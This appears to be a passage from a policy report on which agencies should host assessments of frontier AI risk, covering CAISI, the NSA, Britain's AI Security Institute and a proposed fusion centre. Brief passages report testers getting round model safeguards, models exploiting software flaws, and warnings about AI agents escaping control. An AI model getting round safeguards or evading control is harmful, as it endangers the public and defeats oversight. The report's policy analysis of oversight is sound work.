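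INR's dissent also shows why control of publication matters. The secret estimate of October 2002 included the dissent, but the unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that the government published that month left it out. The White House released the text of the dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion. INR's analysts had kept their own judgement and followed the procedure for dissent, but the public could not read their view while Congress was deciding whether to authorise war.

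Like the host's leaders, any domestic or foreign agency that supplies secret information can keep an assessment from its readers. The agency can forbid others to pass the information on, which may force a joint body to shorten a report or send it to fewer people. These restrictions often protect someone who would be in danger if the information spread, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a restriction is justified or merely convenient for the agency.

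Requirements to report to an outside body, such as NCTC's duty to report to Congress, limit what a host can hide. Public records laws, which led to the release of the Venezuela assessment, are less reliable because someone must first know there is something to request.

A regular publication schedule makes suppression easier to notice. ODNI's long-range forecast normally appeared every four years, so its absence in 2025 would have attracted attention even without an announcement. People are less likely to notice if a one-off study of an embarrassing subject is withheld. JTAC has an advantage because Britain always has a published threat level. A minister can choose the words that accompany an increase, but could not hide the new level for long from the police forces and businesses that use it. The halt to CAISI's reports on frontier AI models also raises the question of who should be able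 to stop publication.

A government that controls publication can release an assessment that supports its policy and keep a contrary one secret, without changing a word of either. Giving the analysts sole authority to publish would prevent this, but they might expose a source or disrupt negotiations they knew nothing about. A less risky arrangement would let the host remove secret details before publication, require it to explain any delay, and give a legislative committee the full text at the same time as ministers.

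### How far the evidence supports a ranking

The power to dismiss people and the power to withhold their work seem to matter more than location. The American accident board shared a headquarters building with the FAA in 1970 and still refused to let the agency revise the collision report. The National Intelligence Council's leaders worked in a different building from Gabbard, but she could dismiss them.

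Control of jobs and control of publication are harder to rank, because they affect different stages of the work. Analysts who fear dismissal may avoid writing anything controversial, even if their body is required to publish on time. If their jobs are secure, they may write excellent, honest assessments, but whoever controls publication can still keep readers from seeing them.

Money matters most to whether a body survives and how much it can do. Gabbard could shrink the cyber centre without disputing any of its assessments. But the fusion centres suggest that paying for a body gives little control over its conclusions unless the payer checks the work and can attach conditions.

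The evidence for this order comes mainly from disputes that became public. Dismissals and withheld reports give people a reason to complain, whereas analysts who gradually adopt the outlook of the people they work beside may never notice. Catalini could detect this kind of change among scientists because they publish their references. Nobody has published a comparable study of threat analysts, so location may matter more than the known cases suggest.

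## The American dispute over who assesses frontier AI models

In 2026 CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of frontier AI models. In November two former officials said that its staff had also been asked to report informally to the White House. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department throughout, so the dispute is about who controls its leadership, its publications and the use of its results, as well as which agency should do the testing.

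### CAISI inside the Commerce Department

CAISI's parent, NIST, develops measurement methods and technical standards, but does not license products. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House's economic staff, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, changed the unit's name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to do more to promote American competitiveness and examine foreign models. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists unclassified evaluations of national security risks among CAISI's tasks.

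CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI's staff might test, for example, whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They then give the developer their findings, but neither the developer nor any other part of the government has to act on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The government could therefore choose whether to publish CAISI's assessments.

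In November 2024, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the AI Safety Institute. It was meant to supply knowledge that a standards institute lacks. For example, a weapons scientist from an Energy Department laboratory can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, which a NIST engineer may not be able to do. The first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA could therefore contribute to the tests before anyone proposed giving it a leading role.

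CAISI is small for this task. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put its funding for the year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. The UK's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Transformer also reported that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

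### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run CAISI as acting director.

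Burns's removal showed CAISI's staff that the White House could remove their director even though he worked in an institute within a department. Nobody appears to have linked the removal to a test result, and Burns had hardly had time to produce one.

The White House was also gaining a role in managing CAISI at about this time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by the news site The Information, cites a senior Commerce official who said this began when Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the unit about six months before October. They were Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

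In May the Commerce Department took down a web notice about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while the administration finished an executive order on testing. Taking down the notice did not necessarily end the agreements.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", but must first consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which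 is part of Homeland Security.

The order names other bodies, not NIST, for that decision. The three lead departments must consult several bodies, including Commerce acting through NIST, about the testing programme as a whole.

A developer can ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The programme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require a licence or permit to release a model.

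The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI works on biological and chemical weapons too. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order left it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. CAISI already had experience of such work, and some administration officials complained to the Journal that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

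Trump issued a second directive on the use of AI in national security on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the Journal, its section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI. The memorandum also directs the NSA and other agencies to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service thought this help could include joint testing.

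### The halt to public assessments

In the week after the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Its unnamed sources said some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together". In her quoted remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

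There was a reasonable case for a short pause. If CAISI had called a model safe a week before the NSA designated it as dangerous, developers would not have known which judgement to follow. That case weakened with time. The administration had finished the voluntary testing framework by August, according to The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models* (2026). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation that month, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

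### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Later in June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took them offline. Mythos had alarmed officials because an earlier version could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

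Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence. It described a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

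In the 2003 dispute over terrorism analysis, those who wanted the analysts housed in Homeland Security expected them to be more useful inside the department that acts on their work. CAISI was inside the department that restricted the models, but it had only a marginal part in the decision. The government has not published CAISI's results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results supported the restrictions or were ignored by officials.

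### The NSA asks for every model

On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA was talking to developers about the voluntary tests, but Kosiba did not name the developers or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

The NSA also wanted to use the models for its own work, so as an assessor it would be judging products it hoped to obtain. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) explains that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks.

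The testing programme would not cover "all the models", though. Earlier in August the White House had told developers that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The NSA can still examine these after release without a developer's permission. But developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so testing before release may matter more for open-weight models than for those that stay on the company's servers.

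### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force is under Jay Clayton, the DNI. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, so Commerce has none of the four leading posts. It will submit its findings to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

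The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027, and the task force had not published its report by 4 December 2026.

The Super Intelligence Force has divided up several kinds of work but has not taken over the testing of models. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, will develop a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Other committees cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the leaders warned companies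 that week that the government would not tolerate late reports of incidents.

The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study AI risk, including cyber security and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and the control of models. CAISI already works on many of these topics. Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks had warned earlier in the year that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. He may be right, but the warning gives critics a reason to want the evidence behind his conclusions.

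Clayton and Cairncross also lead a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary safety pledge that AI companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

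These auditors would add another group of assessors, chosen and paid by the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would have if companies relied on their own evaluators and outside firms. One possible reason to keep government testing is that a company can restrict what its auditor sees or dismiss the auditor. A company can also restrict what a government tester sees if the tester relies on voluntary access, but it does not pay the tester.

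### An informal line to the White House

On 12 October, The Information was the first to report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a less formal arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article does not name the office or give the number of staff who had to report to it, so the former officials may have been describing the plan that The Information had reported or an arrangement that went further.

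The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. In its statement, it instead mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and the risk study, and promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". No fuller official explanation of the reporting line had emerged by early December.

An informal reporting line to the White House makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Congress can ask the Commerce Secretary why a report is late, but he may answer that a White House adviser wanted more work on it. If the adviser asked for it in conversation, there may be no document for Congress to obtain.

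Clayton may also gain influence over CAISI even if its legal home does not change, because he was due to take over Cairncross's office temporarily. If the October plan is still in effect, some of CAISI's senior officials could report to him.

### The case for a civilian host

People who want to keep testing in a civilian agency argue that others can check its work. CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. If a published assessment explains the tests, a university laboratory can repeat them and may find that a model failed because of a badly written instruction, a mistake that could last for years in a classified benchmark.

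Outside criticism is especially useful because the science is immature. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. In his example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right plane ticket will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Problems of this kind suit an institute that specializes in measurement, though Kapoor was not arguing for a particular host.

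Developers have also worked with CAISI for longer and seem to trust it. OpenAI called for it to have more money and responsibility, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with leading developers. This trust matters because voluntary testing cannot work if companies will not hand over their models. But developers may support CAISI partly because it cannot stop a release, while security officials might persuade the government to delay one.

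Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thought few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. A public American standard might reassure them, provided they could see how CAISI reached its results.

The main objection to Commerce is that its job is to promote business. Its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and an alarming assessment could hurt sales in an important American industry. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) pointed out that Lutnick had made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" and told it to help resist burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI's staff may hesitate to publish a weakness that a foreign regulator could then cite.

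Supporters can reply that a department promoting industry may still act against a company, as Commerce did in June, though other officials' heavy influence on that decision weakens the example. Publishing assessments is a better safeguard because outsiders could compare a softened one with their own tests. While CAISI cannot publish, its supporters cannot point to this safeguard, and they also lose one of their main reasons for preferring CAISI.

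CAISI also has to get classified knowledge from elsewhere. Gaps in what the NSA shares could make CAISI's tests unrealistic, even if every member of TRAINS cooperates on less sensitive subjects. People who want the NSA to assess the models begin their argument with this weakness.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA studies how foreign governments break into computer networks, and it breaks into networks itself to collect intelligence. Its testers are therefore better placed than most to judge whether a model has found something an expert attacker would value or repeated an attack that good defences already stop. They can also test a model against realistic copies of sensitive systems without having to explain those systems to outsiders.

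Secrecy can make the test more useful. Hickok opposed the arrangement but acknowledged that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train its model to handle published test problems while leaving similar weaknesses in place.

Some members of Congress would give the NSA more authority. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument concerns private evaluators and does not show that the NSA would do better than CAISI, whose staff could obtain clearances and borrow specialists from other agencies.

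Critics object that almost nobody could check the NSA's judgement. Hickok noted that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Even the developers' own staff might not learn how a model scored if they lacked clearances. The NSA could partly address this by giving the full results to the congressional intelligence committees and a shorter version to the companies that have to defend their networks.

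The agency's interest in using software flaws would be harder to deal with. Suppose a tester uses a new model to find a flaw in a router that American hospitals and a foreign ministry both use. Telling the manufacturer would protect the hospitals but would also close a way into the ministry's network. An agency that both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones has a reason to keep the flaw secret for a while, and patients would bear some of the risk.

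Defenders of the NSA can point out that it also protects sensitive government networks, and that other agencies take part in decisions about disclosing security flaws. Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse, with the NSA and Homeland Security, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. But the order does not specifically require testers to send the clearinghouse every flaw they find while evaluating a model.

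Setting the threshold creates another conflict of interest. A low threshold would make more models "covered", giving developers a reason to offer more of them to the government before release. The NSA could want a low threshold because it expects danger or because it wants early access to better hacking tools. An agency that depends on one company's model might also err the other way and avoid a judgement that would damage the relationship. No public evidence shows that either has happened.

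The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. The NSA has more experience than NIST in protecting secrets, but bringing the most capable models and the hardest tests together there would make any breach more serious.

### The case for the White House

The decisions on Anthropic best illustrate the case for housing CAISI in the White House. Treasury officials, economic advisers, security officials and the Commerce Department all had a stake in them. CAISI understood the technology, but people with better access to the President made the decisions. If CAISI's officials worked with Kratsios and Cairncross, they might get their results to the decision-makers before those people committed to a position.

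Some people also told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House office could press the NSA to share its knowledge of threats and ask the Energy Department to lend a weapons scientist. NIST is much smaller than either organisation and can only request such help.

Critics fear that officials would then alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. One reason for concern is that the administration wants to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime", as Cairncross said on 29 September, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. An assessment that revealed an uncontrolled danger would make such a regime harder to resist. By contrast, the feud with Anthropic gives officials a motive to present that company's models as more dangerous than a rival's.

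Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, worried about what the White House would choose to assess. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter, subject to executive discretion and secrecy, would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA might also give these risks little attention.

Supporters can reply that CAISI was never outside the President's control. The White House removed Burns while he worked for NIST, and it stopped the publications without a new reporting line. This counters the claim that moving a few officials would end CAISI's independence. But staff could still report what a superior expects, as Prendergast warned.

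### Proposals in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would put CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or to its own agency within the department.

The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit frontier developers. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, Defense or State. Energy has supercomputers and national security laboratories, but the White House would still have influence over the director if CAISI moved there.

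Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a different plan on 10 November. Under their American AI Security Act, Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would review powerful models before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

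Their bill would give the test real consequences, which CAISI's assessments have lacked. It would also have the NSA judge whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That is not the agency's speciality, so it would probably have to borrow scientists from the Energy Department and other agencies, much as CAISI does through TRAINS.

### Which changes in output are documented

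Much of the criticism concerns things that have not visibly happened. The table separates those things from the reported changes, based on the public evidence available in early December 2026.

| Change | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI stops publishing model assessments | Reported by two news organisations | Hindustan Times carried the Journal's account in June; Associated Press reported in November that publication had stopped |
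| Commerce removes the notice of testing agreements | Reported | Transformer and the Journal both describe the removal in May |
| CAISI stops testing models | Contradicted as of July | The Journal's and Transformer's sources said that testing continued |
| CAISI stops issuing any public guidance | Contradicted | NSA (2026) announced joint guidance with CAISI and others on managing AI incidents |
| An official softens or deletes a finding | Feared | No public example |
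| The NSA keeps secret a flaw that a model test revealed | Feared | No public example |
| Developers refuse to give the NSA their models | Feared | The NSA has not named the companies taking part |

The lack of a public example is weak evidence that no one has altered a finding, because the halt removed the documents in which outsiders might have noticed a change. If Congress can obtain the documents, it could compare CAISI's internal drafts with the versions that reached the White House and the developers.

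The technical safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute but, according to Transformer, none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing that the British had missed, had too few people to look, or privately reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish.

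## Other hosts for shared assessment of frontier AI risk

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic published, had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since 2023. In July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

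AISI is one government's institute, but companies and other countries can also share the work of assessing frontier AI risk. Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposed an American centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secrets. The leading developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they fund. Governments cooperate through a network of national institutes and an expert report. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of five countries also published a joint warning.

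| Arrangement | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who grants access to models and secrets | Who sets priorities | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | British government | British government | Developers, voluntarily; British security agencies | Ministers and the institute | Ministers and the institute |
| Hersman's proposed centre | Undecided | Government and companies | Developers; American intelligence agencies | Government and companies, starting with biological threats | Undecided; most work would be secret |
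| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Each member, for its own models | Member companies | The Forum and its members |
| Network of national institutes | Each government, for its own institute | Each government | Developers, under separate agreements | The institutes together | Each institute, for its own results |
| International AI Safety Report | British government chose the chair | Mainly the British government | Nobody; it uses published research | The chair and writers, with advice from governments | The chair and writers |
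| Five Eyes statement | No joint leader | Each government | Each country's own agencies | The agencies together | All five, by agreement |

### The AI Security Institute's old and new hosts

DSIT wanted AI companies to do well in Britain. When the government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, the ministerial statement began with a plan to create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world" and treated managing the risks as a condition for that success (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, answered a question about risk by linking AISI's work with national security experts to AI's "potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Officials in such a department might prefer a mild report on a company deciding where to open its next office.

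There is no public example of DSIT toning down a finding. Its interest in growth might have discouraged it from warning businesses about AI, but it did so at least once. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, Liz Kendall, DSIT's Secretary of State, co-wrote a letter telling business leaders that new models could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

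The move to the Cabinet Office did not remove the conflict of interest. Burnham also put a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, and its job includes using AI to promote growth. Narayan, now the AI minister, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). With both jobs, she can take a test result straight to the people who decide, which CAISI's staff struggled to do in the dispute over Mythos, but she also advises on a strategy that an alarming result could disrupt.

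Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a research organisation. She argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, thought such changes take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

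AISI's funding, at least, has not been cut. It receives about $80 million a year, judging by figures in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI also has links with the security agencies, though it is not part of one. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and the two are planning with the digital department to contain AI agents that get out of control (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It also contributes expertise to MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre. These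 links weaken the argument that testers must work inside an intelligence agency, although outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies withhold from AISI.

### Powers over companies and protection from ministers

AISI has no statutory basis, so Burnham did not need an Act of Parliament to move it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

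The question came up again in June 2026, in a Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Mythos and Fable, including some that could reveal instructions for producing dangerous substances, and Anthropic had released the models anyway. A peer asked the government to let AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before their release. Anthropic may have fixed some of the faults by then, so the release alone does not prove that it ignored the tests.

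A power to block launches would make companies take AISI's findings more seriously, but would not protect AISI from pressure by ministers. It might increase that pressure, because a company facing a blocked launch would lobby the government harder. Protecting AISI would require other provisions, such as fixed terms for its directors and a right to publish.

In October 2026 Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

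Parliamentary committees question AISI, but they have had trouble arranging meetings with it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI and heard nothing definite until September. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI changed hosts in July, which may explain the delay.

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair a public research funding agency. Clifford's case does not involve AISI directly, but people who might later work for an AI company have a reason to stay on good terms with it now, whichever department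 employs them.

### A letter the prime minister chose to publish

AISI publishes research on its own website, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government has been less open about which models AISI receives. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament).

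On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI would soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. They published the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the next day on a website that still described AISI as part of DSIT. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

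A government that hopes AI will drive growth might have preferred not to hear this, so the letter is some evidence of AISI's independence. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked AISI to publish it. He was about to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's year leading the G20, and the letter helped him make the case. AISI's independence would have been tested more if the letter had concluded that his agreement would not work.

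### How Washington interrupted British testing

AISI's access to models has always depended on developers' consent. In 2024, MPs reported that AISI could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

In September 2026 AISI disclosed that it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed later that month that the Trump administration had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. The administration wanted to ensure the models were secure before they were shared abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold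 new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had kept a model from AISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the Americans but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

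No British host could have prevented the interruption. Neither MI5 nor a separate body established by British statute could make an American company hand over a model against the US government's wishes. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the company might then choose not to sell it there. A host close to the prime minister may help AISI recover its access. Burnham met Trump in New York that September, but it is not known whether their meeting affected the decision.

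### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman, who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, compared the June dispute over Mythos to a "pickup game" in which the government and Anthropic made up the rules as they went. She expected a similar crisis over biology, where the evidence would be more secret and companies would have no established way to discuss it with the government.

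Her AI Threat Fusion Center would let classified information travel in both directions. For example, a company might notice five accounts asking its model detailed questions about the same dangerous virus. It would send the centre the questions and the model's answers without the users' names. An analyst there might then find a secret report about a foreign laboratory working on that virus. Most of the company's engineers have no clearance to read it, so the analyst would write them a version that leaves out the source and tells them what to look for. The company would adjust the software that screens requests and report what the software catches.

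The centre would also test models using secret knowledge of real weapons programmes, judge whether scientific data was too dangerous to release, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman wanted it to start with biological threats because other bodies already shared more information about cyber attacks. The Super Intelligence Force's planned system for reporting breaches would cover some of what companies might tell the government, but little of what companies need to learn from the government.

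Hersman would bar the government from using the shared data to punish companies through regulation or law enforcement. She pointed out that a company can face civil penalties or criminal charges for passing on findings covered by export controls, so saying nothing is often safer. After the June restrictions, few companies would volunteer damaging evidence without such a promise. But a careless developer might send the centre embarrassing facts to shield itself. The ban would be easier to defend if it covered only the shared data and left regulators free to act on the same facts when they learned them elsewhere.

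She would also keep the centre out of domestic policing and the collection of foreign intelligence. A company that reports a suspicious customer would then know that the centre itself could not arrest him or recruit him as an informant. The centre would still need some way to alert the FBI to an imminent attack, and each alert would risk drawing it into policing.

Companies and government would share control of the centre. This would give the companies a reason to take part, but also a say in a body that assesses their products. They could reasonably help decide how to protect shared data. But if they could also vote on the wording of assessments, a company might bargain over a finding about its own model or press for a harsher one about a rival's.

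Hersman models her proposed centre on NCTC, which brings together analysts from several agencies and has legal rules for protecting information about Americans. NCTC's difficulties with the FBI in late 2025 show that a statute does not guarantee that agencies will share information. Her centre would also need cooperation from companies, over which the President has less authority than over the FBI.

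#### A federal fusion point

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, made a related proposal in its national security playbook. As Hersman describes it, the government would designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". An existing office could probably start this work sooner than a new centre could, but companies and agencies would have to trust the office's current leaders and habits.

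The playbook also proposes a reserve of vetted experts whom the government could call on when needed, and secondments in which employers would keep paying the staff they lent, without reimbursement. Secondments would give the government access to people whose AI company salaries it could not match. But an engineer still paid by OpenAI would have good reason to assess its models leniently. The centre could exclude her from assessments of OpenAI's products, though she might be the person who understood them best.

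### Where the fusion centre could sit

Hersman listed finding the centre's "primary residence" among its first tasks but did not choose a host. Each of the main candidates would make one of her conditions easier to meet and another harder.

**The NSA** already has secure networks and cleared staff that would otherwise take years to acquire. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so the separation Hersman wants between analysis and collection would have to exist within the agency itself. Companies might suspect that the NSA would pass the flaws they reported to its own hackers.

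**The Office of the Director of National Intelligence** is closest to her model. It already hosts the National Counterterrorism Center and can borrow analysts from the other agencies. But Gabbard's 2025 cuts showed that a director can break up even a joint centre provided for in law.

**Homeland Security** has long experience of sharing warnings with private companies. It also contains large police and immigration services, so companies and their users might worry that information sent to the department could reach an investigator.

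**The Commerce Department** could build on CAISI, which the developers know and seem to trust. CAISI would need far more secure equipment. The greater difficulty is that Commerce imposed the June export controls, so a developer that reported a dangerous capability would be giving the evidence to the department that could stop it from selling the model abroad. The bar on punitive use would have to prevent one office from using evidence against a developer that had given it to another office under the same secretary.

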